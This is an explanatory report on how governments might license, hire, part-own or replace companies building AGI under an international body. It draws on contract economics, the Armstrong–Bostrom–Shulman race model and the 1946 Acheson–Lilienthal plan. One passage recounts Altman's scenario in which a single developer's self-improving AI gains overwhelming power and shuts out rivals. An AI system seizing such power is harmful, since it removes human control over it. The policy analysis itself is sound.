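# Choosing and overseeing the companies that build AGI under international arrangements

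## What it means for governments to have AGI built by companies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. A handful of companies are trying to build it, nearly all of them in the United States or China. Other governments have an interest in the outcome but very little say in it. One option is for several governments to have AGI built under their joint authority, for which they would need to set up an international body with its own decision rules. That body would start with few of the resources needed to build AGI, because the companies have the expertise, the staff and most of the computers. The companies would therefore probably do much of the building, and the governments would have to settle the terms.

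A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a developer is a company or laboratory that trains such models. Training is an enormous calculation that adjusts the numbers inside the model, called its weights, until it performs well. The weights are the valuable product because anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. A thief or a departing partner can copy them like any other file.

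Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The usual unit for a company's whole stock of machines is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100 chip made by Nvidia.

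### Who builds frontier models

Five American developers lead in compute: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are rough median estimates (the range for DeepMind runs from 1 to 2.5 million), but compute has clearly grown. Epoch AI infers from OpenAI's disclosures of its electrical power use that the company's computing power rose about seventeenfold in two years.

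China's AI companies include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and France has Mistral. Universities now make almost no notable models on their own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies made 87 and academic laboratories working alone made one. Fifty of the models came from the United States and 30 from China. Researchers at Epoch AI pick the list by hand, so the exact share means little, but different choices would be unlikely to close the gap between companies and universities.

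The companies' lead is harder to measure in years. One well-documented public effort is Apertus, a language model from two Swiss federal universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre (CSCS). In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), Federico Magnolfi, an engineer at a Swiss firm that uses the model, estimated that the first version was around two years behind the best American models at its launch in 2025. This is one person's estimate, but the Apertus team's own test results also suggest that it lags. Its largest model does much worse in programming, mathematics and reasoning than other models of similar size whose weights anyone can download.

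Part of this gap is deliberate. The Apertus team trains only on data that it can disclose, which rules out some useful material. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) announcement of version 1.5 that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A survey of the field that CSCS (2026) presented in April shows the same division. The developers that keep their weights private, or publish the weights and little else, are all companies, while the named developers that publish everything are all public or non-profit institutions. Apertus is therefore weak evidence about what a public laboratory could do with a frontier budget.

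The budgets are very far apart. The programme behind Apertus received grants of ten million GPU-hours a year on the Swiss national supercomputer, according to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work). If one Swiss GPU counts as one H100, the machines OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do that year's work in about six hours. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year.

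Chinese government guidance funds have invested an estimated $184 billion in AI firms since 2000, according to Quartz's summary of Stanford's index. That averages about $7 billion a year, a seventh of OpenAI's compute bill for 2026, though the average surely understates recent years. Even this public money went to companies. Governments and universities are still buying machines, but more slowly than companies are. Epoch AI found that the computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold. The private share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

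A developer may not own the computers it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An international body that contracted with OpenAI would therefore depend on OpenAI's contracts with the firms that own its computers, and the body would not be a party to those contracts.

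An international body would also depend on the host state, meaning the state where a developer has its offices, staff or data centres, and whose law and police can therefore reach it. For the five leading developers, this is above all the United States. Inc. Russia reported that in June 2026 the American government placed export restrictions on Anthropic out of concern about possible vulnerabilities in its model Fable, and that the company closed access to the model for a time. Because an international body has no police, it could impose similar restrictions only if the host state agreed to act for it or had bound itself by treaty to do so.

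### Four relations with a developer

An international body can license a developer, hire it, hold shares in it, or replace it with a laboratory of its own. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. One would build expert consensus, another would set and perhaps monitor safety standards, a third would develop and distribute frontier AI, and a fourth would do safety research. The third, an international partnership of public and private organisations called the "Frontier AI Collaborative", comes closest to governments having AI built for them.

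Under a licence, the company keeps building with its own money and for its own profit. The international body sets conditions, inspects, and can refuse permission to train or release a model. This is by far the cheapest arrangement for governments, because they don't have to raise $50 billion. But the company still decides what to build and keeps the result. Inspectors would start at a disadvantage, because the leading developers now publish little about how they work. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code.

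If the body hires the developer as a contractor, the developer does the work under agreed terms and the body pays. The research organisation Forethought has proposed an arrangement of this kind, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. Hiring lets governments say what they want built, but the contractor knows far more about the work than its client does, which economists call a principal-agent problem. An AI contractor would also have other customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its products to around a billion people, so a government project would compete with a large business for the same machines and engineers.

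Governments could instead buy part of the company, directly or through the body, and oversee it through shareholder votes and board seats. They would then see the company's internal workings and receive part of the profits. But other owners can outvote a minority shareholder, and a government whose shares gain value when a model sells well has a reason to want it released early. Such a government might not oversee the company more strictly than one with no stake.

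If the international body ran its own laboratory, it would avoid the conflict with private owners, but it would need chips and staff whom the companies now employ. Chips may be less of an obstacle than they seem. The five leading developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while Stanford HAI puts the world's total at 17 million, so most AI compute was being used for other purposes. But the same few American firms owned most of it, so a public laboratory that wanted to start quickly would probably have to rent from them, and would then depend on contractors for compute instead of for developing AGI.

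A body can also combine these relations. It might hire one developer and license all the others, or ask for shares as part of its payment.

### Four decisions

Whatever their relationship with the companies, the governments have to decide which developer will do the work, how to pay it, who can stop it, and who owns what it makes.

Choosing a developer also means choosing a host state, which may matter more to member governments than the merits of the laboratories. Governments with a leading developer at home will want it to win, while the others will worry about giving public money, and a lead over everyone else, to another country's company. The international body could pick one firm by competition or negotiation, or keep several at work in case one fails. Keeping several costs more and spreads the most sensitive knowledge more widely. A licensing body faces a similar choice, since it must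 decide who may build AGI at all.

The way a government pays a developer affects which work the developer rushes or neglects. A company whose fee depends on finishing by a certain date has a reason to cut short its safety tests, unless the contract also pays for the tests. Payment can also include the right to sell the finished model or to apply what the company learned to its other products. Either right could be worth more than any fee a government would offer.

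More parties can stop the work than a contract might suggest. The international body's members can vote to halt, if their rules allow it and they can agree in time. The host state can use its law to stop the work. The firm that owns the data centre can cut the power, and the developer's engineers can end a training run. These parties may disagree, and those who operate the machines can act fastest but may not have the legal right to decide.

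An ownership clause in a contract could easily lump together the weights, the code and methods that produced them, the computers, and the income from selling access. Legal title to the weights is of little use to a body that has no copy of them, or has a copy but no computers to run it on. A body that can cancel the contract but cannot take the weights and methods to another firm must either put up with its contractor or lose the work.

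### Altman's three outcomes

In the week of 13 October 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, put much the same choices to his staff. He described three ways the contest to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might end. This account comes from The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, which several outlets retold.

One possible outcome is an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks on the use of nuclear energy. The new inspectorate would audit the most powerful systems before release and track compute use worldwide, according to Infobae. It would need the cooperation of every country that builds frontier models, including China. This is licensing in the sense used above, with developers staying separate and keeping what they make.

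Altman called another outcome the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who years ago spoke of an AI organisation like CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that many states run together. The main AI laboratories would merge into one organisation or work under its authority, and it would supply models to its member countries. This falls between hiring the developers and replacing them. Governments would not have to choose among developers, but they would have no rival firm to turn to if the joint organisation did badly.

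In the remaining outcome, a single developer builds AI that can improve itself, gains overwhelming economic power, and shuts its rivals out of computing, which Altman described as melting their GPUs. He named this outcome after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI safety. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* quotes him telling staff, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He said he included it for completeness. A government would have none of the four relations with such a company, except perhaps that of customer.

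Altman's preferred outcome is the least certain part of the story. Infobae wrote that he favoured the inspectorate, while Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* said only that he appeared to. Inc. Russia described OpenAI's position as still unclear, with a decision due within a year. His public record leans towards inspection. OpenAI proposed an agency of this type in May 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that in 2026 Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company asked the United States to lead on global standards for frontier and self-improving AI, days before Altman was to brief the UN Security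 Council. He may well be sincere, but of the arrangements that give governments real authority, inspection requires the least of OpenAI, because the company would keep its models and its profits.

Inc. Russia reported that Altman also complained to staff that there were few proposals for limiting the speed of AI development and hardly any workable ones. He reportedly said that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind its rivals in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors who buy in before governments reach any agreement will expect the models and the income to stay with the company, and an international body set up later would have to buy them out or bargain with them.

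## How a contract shapes what a developer does

Governments face a principal-agent problem even before they sign a contract, because they cannot see a bidder's true quality. Every laboratory will say it can build AGI safely, and a weak one has at least as much reason to say so as a strong one. After signing, governments cannot see how much effort the developer makes. If a model passes its safety tests, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the engineers searched hard for faults or picked tests they expected it to pass.

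A shortage of bidders may matter less than expected when a contract is first awarded. Kang and Miller (2015) consider three ways a government can gain by restricting who bids: it spends less on judging the bids, it is more likely to get the contractor it favours, and it may pay a lower price. So an international body with only five or ten plausible developers could still get reasonable terms at first. But it would have few alternatives if it later wanted to replace the winner.

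### Who pays when costs rise

Suppose the body expects a training programme to cost $10 billion, but it costs $15 billion (the figures are invented). Under a fixed-price contract for $10 billion, the developer loses $5 billion. Under a cost-plus contract with a fee of $1 billion, the body pays $16 billion and the developer still makes its profit.

Under a milestone contract, the body pays in stages, for example $2.5 billion each time the developer passes one of four agreed tests. The developer bears the overruns, as it does under a fixed price. If it fails the third test, it has received $5 billion and must fund its own work until it passes. The body risks only what it has already paid, but it has to write the tests in advance, and the developer will work towards passing them.

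Buyers use cost-plus contracts even though these give vendors "only a minimum incentive to control costs", according to the American purchasing rules quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts*. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, offer an explanation drawn from the building industry. A fixed price needs a full design, which is expensive to write, and every later change to the design means another negotiation. Under cost-plus, the buyer can change the design at little expense. In their model, cost-plus therefore becomes the better choice as projects get more complex. Nobody can write a full design for AGI, so on this argument a fixed price for the whole job would be a mistake.

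American policy has been moving the other way. An executive order of 30 April 2026 requires the head of each federal agency to review its ten largest contracts without a fixed price and try to renegotiate them, the National Law Review reports. Since 15 July, officials have needed an approved written justification before they invite bids for most contracts without a fixed price. The law firm Wiley notes in *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16* that fixed-price contracts with a bonus based only on factors other than cost are exempt. An agency could therefore fix the price and pay a separate fee for safety. These rules would not bind an international body, but they would apply if an American agency did the buying for it.

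### Paying for what can be measured

A separate fee for safety raises a problem that economists have studied in other trades. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the example of schoolteachers. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' scores in basic skills, they will teach more basic skills and spend less time on curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't measure. Some will also cheat, as a South Carolina teacher did in 1989 when she passed test answers to her geography classes to improve her own performance rating.

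A developer has the same choice between work that scores well and work that is hard to score. Let *c* be the amount of capability work it does and *s* the amount of safety work. Its own cost of doing both is

(*c*² + *s*²)/2 + *cs*/2

The last term makes each kind of work more expensive the more the developer does of the other, because both need the same engineers and chips. The body pays *ac* + *bs*, so *a* is the bonus for a unit of capability work and *b* the bonus for a unit of safety work. The developer adds work of each kind until one more unit would cost as much as it earns:

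*c* + *s*/2 = *a*

*s* + *c*/2 = *b*

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the solution is *c* = 1 and *s* = 0. The developer does no safety work, even though the body offers to pay for it. At *c* = 1, even the first bit of safety work would cost the developer 0.5 per unit, which is all the body would pay for it.

Now suppose the body halves the capability bonus, so that *a* = *b* = 0.5. Then *c* and *s* are both 1/3, and the body gets more safety work without paying a higher rate for it.

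The body could also raise the safety bonus, *b*. With *a* = 1, setting *b* to 0.75 would also bring *s* to 1/3, and *c* would stay above 0.8. This is clearly better if the body can measure safety properly. If it can't, a large safety bonus will mostly produce good scores on whatever it does measure, and cutting the capability bonus is the safer way to get real safety work.

The lower bonus reduces capability work by two thirds. It is still better overall if the body values a unit of capability work at 1 and a unit of safety work at more than 1. This comparison counts the developer's costs but leaves out the payments, which only move money between the two sides. An unsafe AGI might be worth nothing to the governments, or less than nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse a similar case, in which a homeowner hires a builder whose work is worthless without care that nobody can measure. The best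 contract then pays a flat sum and no bonus for finishing on time. Their result depends on builders who will do a fair amount of careful work without a bonus, whereas the developer in the example above does nothing unless someone pays it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong bonuses, and the rest to another, with weaker ones. An international body could pay one firm by results to train the model and pay another a flat fee to look for faults in it. This works for testing, but much safety work is part of training, so the body couldn't give it to a separate firm.

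They also find that an employer should restrict a worker's outside business most tightly when the work inside is hard to measure. Safety is hard to measure, so this suggests that a body that cares about it should choose a developer with no other customers. None of the leading developers meets that condition, and they seem unlikely to give up their commercial products for a government contract.

### Savings that the contract allows

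*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines contracts that cannot specify everything in advance. The manager of a facility such as a prison can work on cutting its costs or improving its quality, but the contract cannot describe either kind of change beforehand. Suppose a private contractor finds a way to save $3 million that makes the service $2 million worse. If the contract does not forbid the change, the contractor keeps the $3 million and ignores the $2 million loss, so it puts too much effort into finding such savings. For an improvement in quality, however, the contractor needs the government to agree to pay, and the two sides split the gain.

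A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change. The government can also replace the employee and still keep part of any idea the employee had, so the employee gains less from coming up with one. Private provision therefore usually costs less, but its quality may be higher or lower.

Hart and colleagues admit that their evidence from prisons is thin. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. The state's evaluators still rated all three highly and thought the prisons might have counted injuries differently. There is stronger evidence from ESMOR, a firm that ran a detention centre for immigrants in New Jersey. It won the contract with a very low bid that assumed low wages, then hired former warehouse guards. It also told its guards not to share information with the government officials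 on site. After a riot in 1995, the immigration service found that ESMOR had broken the contract's terms on training, but the service had itself done less than it could to enforce the contract.

A very low bid to build AGI might come from a developer that plans to save money on whatever the contract doesn't specify. Safety staff and slow, careful testing would be easy to cut.

Hart and colleagues think that governments should buy weapons from private firms, because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform and because firms have strong reasons to invent. But they think governments should run their armed forces themselves. In their extreme example, a private company that owns a country's nuclear weapons could withhold them in an emergency until the government paid more. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract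 before acting against a company, and by then it might be too late.

Building AGI, like building weapons, calls for the kind of invention at which private firms do well. But a company that controlled the finished system could have the power that Hart and colleagues fear from a private army. This suggests that governments could hire a company to build AGI but should be much more reluctant to let that company control it afterward. The case for hiring a company is also weaker for AGI than for weapons, because a buyer can test a missile against its specification, and nobody has a specification of that kind for a safe AGI.

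### Lock-in and second suppliers

Once work has started, each side finds it hard to leave. The developer's staff know how the model works, and a new firm might need a year or more to catch up. This dependence on one contractor, called lock-in, lets the developer ask a high price whenever the governments want a change that the contract doesn't cover.

Changing a contract after it is awarded is expensive even in simple work. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimated that adapting highway paving contracts after the award cost an average of about ten percent of the winning bid, much more than the cost of bidders' private information or local market power. Paving is old and well understood, and another firm can usually finish the road, so the figure for AGI would probably be much higher.

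In theory, a government could recover the money in advance by auctioning the contract to the highest bidder. Hart and colleagues doubt that this works when the contractor will later have great power, because the contractor may not have enough money to pay for that power at the start and banks may not lend it the rest.

A step-in right lets the funder take over the work, or pass it to another firm, if the contractor fails to deliver. It is useful only if another firm is ready to take over, so the funder may have to pay a second supplier from the start. The US Air Force did this in a drone programme worth about $6 billion, picking two of five competing firms to go on to manufacturing. For AGI, a full second supplier could nearly double the cost. The funder could spend less by paying a second developer to follow the work closely and train smaller models, but that developer would need time to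 scale up if it had to take over.

The body could instead promise to buy from whoever succeeds, as the international programme COVAX did with vaccine companies. This leaves more of the risk of failure with the developers.

### What a contest can find

A contest helps when a buyer can't easily see how good a developer is, because it lets the buyer compare proposals. The European Union used a contest in 2026 to choose a developer. The organisers of a contest have to decide how precisely to describe what they want, and there is good evidence on this from much smaller awards.

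*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied research awards that the US Air Force makes to small firms. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force asked for something specific, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and firms that scored above a cut-off won. The study covered 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before. It compared winners and losers near the cut-off, where firms are much alike.

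Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, of venture capital investment by 12 points, and of a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these, even though conventional awards paid about $150,000 and open awards about $50,000. A conventional award did seem to raise a firm's chance of winning more awards from the same programme, which Howell and colleagues interpret as lock-in, but the statistical evidence for this increase is weak.

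Open competitions drew younger firms, which could have explained the result. Howell and colleagues therefore looked at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before they tried an open one. Among these firms, winning an open competition still raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points.

A buyer who knows less than the bidders should probably let them propose the method. The study cannot show how to choose a safe developer, because it did not measure safety and its awards were tiny by AI standards. The Air Force loses $50,000 when it picks an unsuitable small firm. An international body could not learn by trying out many developers this cheaply, at least not for full-scale training.

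### The race model

A contest also gives each developer a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

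A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. It also loses ε/*n*, because it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway and its AI is now more dangerous. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

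*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at complete safety, if this comes to more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams 80% of the time. If the teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the figures rise to 67% and 83%. More teams usually increase the danger, but they can lower it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The winner is then likely to be a strong team that did not need to take risks.

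A team with no rivals has nothing to gain by cutting safety, so its risk in the model is zero. An international body that hired one developer would get this benefit only if the others stopped. If it hired one of five and the other four carried on, there would still be five teams and a risk of 80%. If it built up a new developer to compete with the five, the risk would rise to 83%. Merging the five into two would lower the risk to 50%.

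In this formula, the risk depends on *e* times *n*, so enmity matters as much as the number of teams. Halving *e* lowers the risk from 80% to 60% with five teams and removes it with two. A body could therefore keep a second supplier without starting a dangerous race if it promised the loser a good share of the proceeds and no one outside was racing.

The exact percentages mean little, because the model assumes that any team can have complete safety if it is willing to go slowly, and nobody knows whether that is true of AGI. The model also leaves out deadlines, and a large bonus for finishing early would hurry even a developer with no rivals. The direction of the result still seems right, and it matters for how to run a contest. The Air Force never publishes the losers' names, and no firm sees its own score. An international body could do the same, although developers already publish so many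 test results that they have a fair idea of how they compare with one another.

### Several governments paying one developer

The analysis so far has treated the international body as a single buyer. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies the case where several principals each make their own offer to the same agent. The agent responds to the total of these offers, and any principal can use its own offer to cancel part of another's, so the offers are stable only when no principal wants to change the total.

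They find that the principals pay as little as possible for the effort they get, but usually get too little of it. With *J* principals, each weighs only 1/*J* of the gain from more effort against the full extra cost of encouraging it. Ten governments acting separately would each count only a tenth of the benefit, so they would offer weak incentives. The problem disappears if the agent does not mind risk. That might be true of a developer with a small government contract, but is unlikely to be true of one that had staked most of its business on the contract.

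Governments that decide together count as one principal, even if they disagree. Bernheim and Whinston compare them to shareholders, who argue about a company's aims but set managers' pay by a common procedure. Another remedy is an intermediary that collects the principals' offers and makes one offer to the agent. An international body with a single contract could be that intermediary, but Bernheim and Whinston stress that the principals must then have no direct dealings with the agent.

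That condition would be hard to keep. Suppose the body pays *a* = *b* = 0.5, as in the example above, and gets 1/3 of each kind of work. Then the host state's defence ministry, which wants a capable model for itself, offers the developer another 0.5 for each unit of capability work. This raises the total capability bonus to 1, and safety work falls to zero. That could happen without the ministry wanting it or knowing about it. A large commercial customer could have the same effect. COMSAT, the American company that managed Intelsat, had a related conflict of interest.

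Careful monitoring might help. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes that the principals monitor the agent only under certain conditions, so that the agent gains by doing its tasks together instead of trading one off against another. This works only if the agent's dislike of risk falls quickly enough as it gets richer, and it is hard to know whether a given developer meets that condition.

### Reputation, staff values and repeat business

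Most contractors do decent work most of the time, including work that no one checks, and contract terms are only part of the reason.

The hope of more business can restrain a developer. Howell and colleagues think the open awards worked partly because a firm that did well could expect much larger military contracts afterwards. A developer that hoped to build the next model for the same governments would likewise have a reason not to cheat them on this one. But AGI might be the last contract that matters, and a company that expects it to bring overwhelming economic power has little reason to worry about the next round of bidding.

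Reputation should matter more, since a serious accident could ruin a developer that depends on public trust and outside investors. But a developer's reputation suffers only from faults that people can see. Hart and colleagues expect competition to work well among schools, where parents can judge the quality, and less well among hospitals, where patients often can't tell that someone has skimped on their care. AI safety looks more like the hospital case, because a fault may stay hidden until long after the model is in use.

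Staff values are probably the strongest part of the reply. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point, and that without bonuses they will divide their effort as their employer asks. Many people who work on AI safety chose the field because they care about it. In the worked example, suppose this concern is worth 0.5 to the developer per unit of safety work. If the body also pays a safety bonus of 0.5, *b* is in effect 1, and even with a capability bonus of 1 the developer does 2/3 of a unit of each kind of work. If the body relies on the staff's values alone, *b* is only 0.5, and the same capability bonus reduces safety work to zero. So even governments that trust a developer's staff have good reason to keep the capability bonus low.

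## The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to work out a position for the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs. David Lilienthal, head of the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone.

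Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues drew up their plan within eight weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would itself carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. Nations and private firms could do other atomic work under licence.

### The case against inspection

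The consultants first tried to design a system of inspection. Nations would promise not to make bombs but would keep their own mines and plants, which international inspectors would check. But peaceful and military programmes use the same plants for most stages of production. A bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors make, or uranium-235, which enrichment plants separate from ordinary uranium. Either material can also fuel a power station, so an inspector who finds a plant learns little about its owner's intentions.

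Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they inspected, because they could hardly look for a kind of factory they did not know existed. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able scientists would take a job that consisted of auditing and searching for signs of bad faith. A single enrichment plant of one type would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments. The inspectors' questions would imply that the host government might be lying, and a nation that suspected its neighbour would have a reason to start its own secret programme.

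The consultants proposed making the activity itself illegal for anyone except the Authority. Any uranium mine run by anyone else would then be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. Inspectors would not have to find out what happened to the ore, as they would if nations could mine for peaceful purposes. The Authority would still need inspectors, but fewer of them, and many would be its own engineers, who knew the technology from working on it.

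This verdict on inspection was probably too harsh. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects plants that nations own, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. But alliances and cost are part of the reason so few states have them, and the agency's inspectors missed a secret Iraqi programme in the 1980s while checking the sites Iraq had declared.

### Dangerous and safe work

Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it helped solve any of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. This test divided activities roughly as follows.

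| Activity | Who would do it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority | It owns or leases the deposits |
| Enrichment, and reactors that make plutonium | The Authority | It owns the plants and the product |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | Nobody else may do it |
| Power reactors with denatured fuel | Nations and firms | Licence, approved design, leased fuel, frequent visits |
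| Small research reactors | Nations and firms | Licence, leased fuel, occasional visits |
| Use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone | Almost none |

Denatured fuel contains an added substance that makes it useless in a bomb until a skilled team removes it. The Authority would own this fuel and lease it out, and the lease would give the Authority's staff the right to enter the plant. They would come mainly as engineers offering help, and Barnard and colleagues expected these visits to reveal more than formal inspections would. An operator who stole the fuel from a power reactor would still need two or three years to make a few bombs.

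The licensed work depended on the Authority's own work because only the Authority's plants could make the fuel. Those plants would also generate about as much power as all the licensed reactors together, so an international monopoly would own about half of any large atomic power industry.

The consultants expected the line between dangerous and safe to move as science advanced. They thought only a body doing leading research could redraw it, which was another reason for the Authority to build things as well as police them. Doubts about the line arose almost at once. According to a press release issued less than two weeks after the report was published (US State Department, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946), General Leslie Groves had gathered leading scientists from the bomb project to examine how much safety denaturing gave. By June the American delegate was telling the UN that the public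 had overestimated that safety.

A host state could also seize a plant. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) concedes in its chapter on organisation that an international guard could be little more than a token. The consultants instead proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that a country that seized those on its own soil would gain no lead over the others. Such a country would also need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war, and everyone would know what it was doing.

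### Baruch's penalties

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate to the commission, presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946. Most of it followed the consultants, but Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, which was looser than their wording. The Authority would have to manage the plants that made bomb material and own their output, but it might not have to own the plants themselves. A company could perhaps have kept its factory and worked under the Authority's orders, although Baruch did not discuss this.

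Baruch's larger change was to add penalties. The treaty would fix punishments in advance for offences such as holding a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto a punishment. Baruch wanted no veto in these cases. The original plan had no system of penalties and, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, relied on transparency and cooperation.

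It is hard to see how much changing the voting rule would have achieved. Punishing a great power for building bombs would have meant risking war with it, and governments would have decided for themselves whether to take that risk under any voting rule. TIME's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were already privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic".

### The Soviet answer and the vote

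Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons first and leave most of the control system for later. According to an American chronology that the advocacy group ICAAD has put online, states would have had to destroy their bombs within three months of ratification. Baruch had proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working.

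The sequence of steps the Americans proposed favoured the United States. Barnard and colleagues knew this, and had assured their government that if the plan collapsed at any point during the transition, the United States would still be ahead in atomic weapons. The Soviet Union would meanwhile have opened its territory to foreign geologists and given up its atomic programme.

The commission voted ten to none for the American plan on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to *1946*, a newspaper report from the day (Kihss, 1946). The two sides were closer on some points than the vote suggests. Gromyko accepted that inspectors could carry out their daily business by majority vote, without a veto, but he objected to losing the veto over punishments.

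He also objected to the Authority owning plants, which matters more for a body that would build AGI. In February 1947, he complained that the plan gave the Authority "even the right to possess and manage the plants", according to the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). Three weeks later he went further, arguing that unlimited international control would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs and that countries would split the profits according to their shares, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a news report from New York. Dropping the penalties alone would therefore probably not have won Soviet agreement.

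Perhaps no proposal would have led to an agreement. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

The plan then slowly lapsed. By June 1948 the United States was asking to suspend the commission's work. The Ukrainian delegate in the UN Security Council called this request an attempt to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions against atomic weapons. The Assembly endorsed the American plan by 40 votes to 6 that November, but it could not make the Soviet Union join. In September 1949, according to ICAAD, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic device. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

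### American plants and their operators

Barnard and colleagues wrote that the Authority would own and operate its plants. They paid little attention to whether it might hire companies to run them, even though companies were running the American plants it would have taken over. DuPont had built and was operating the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. A subsidiary of Union Carbide ran one of the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The government owned the sites, the machines and everything they produced, an arrangement known as government-owned, contractor-operated.

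Congress made this the peacetime system in August 1946, while the UN talks were still going on. A new civilian agency, with Lilienthal as its first chairman, took over the plants and kept hiring companies to run them. The law gave the agency much the same monopoly over American bomb materials that the Authority would have had over the world's.

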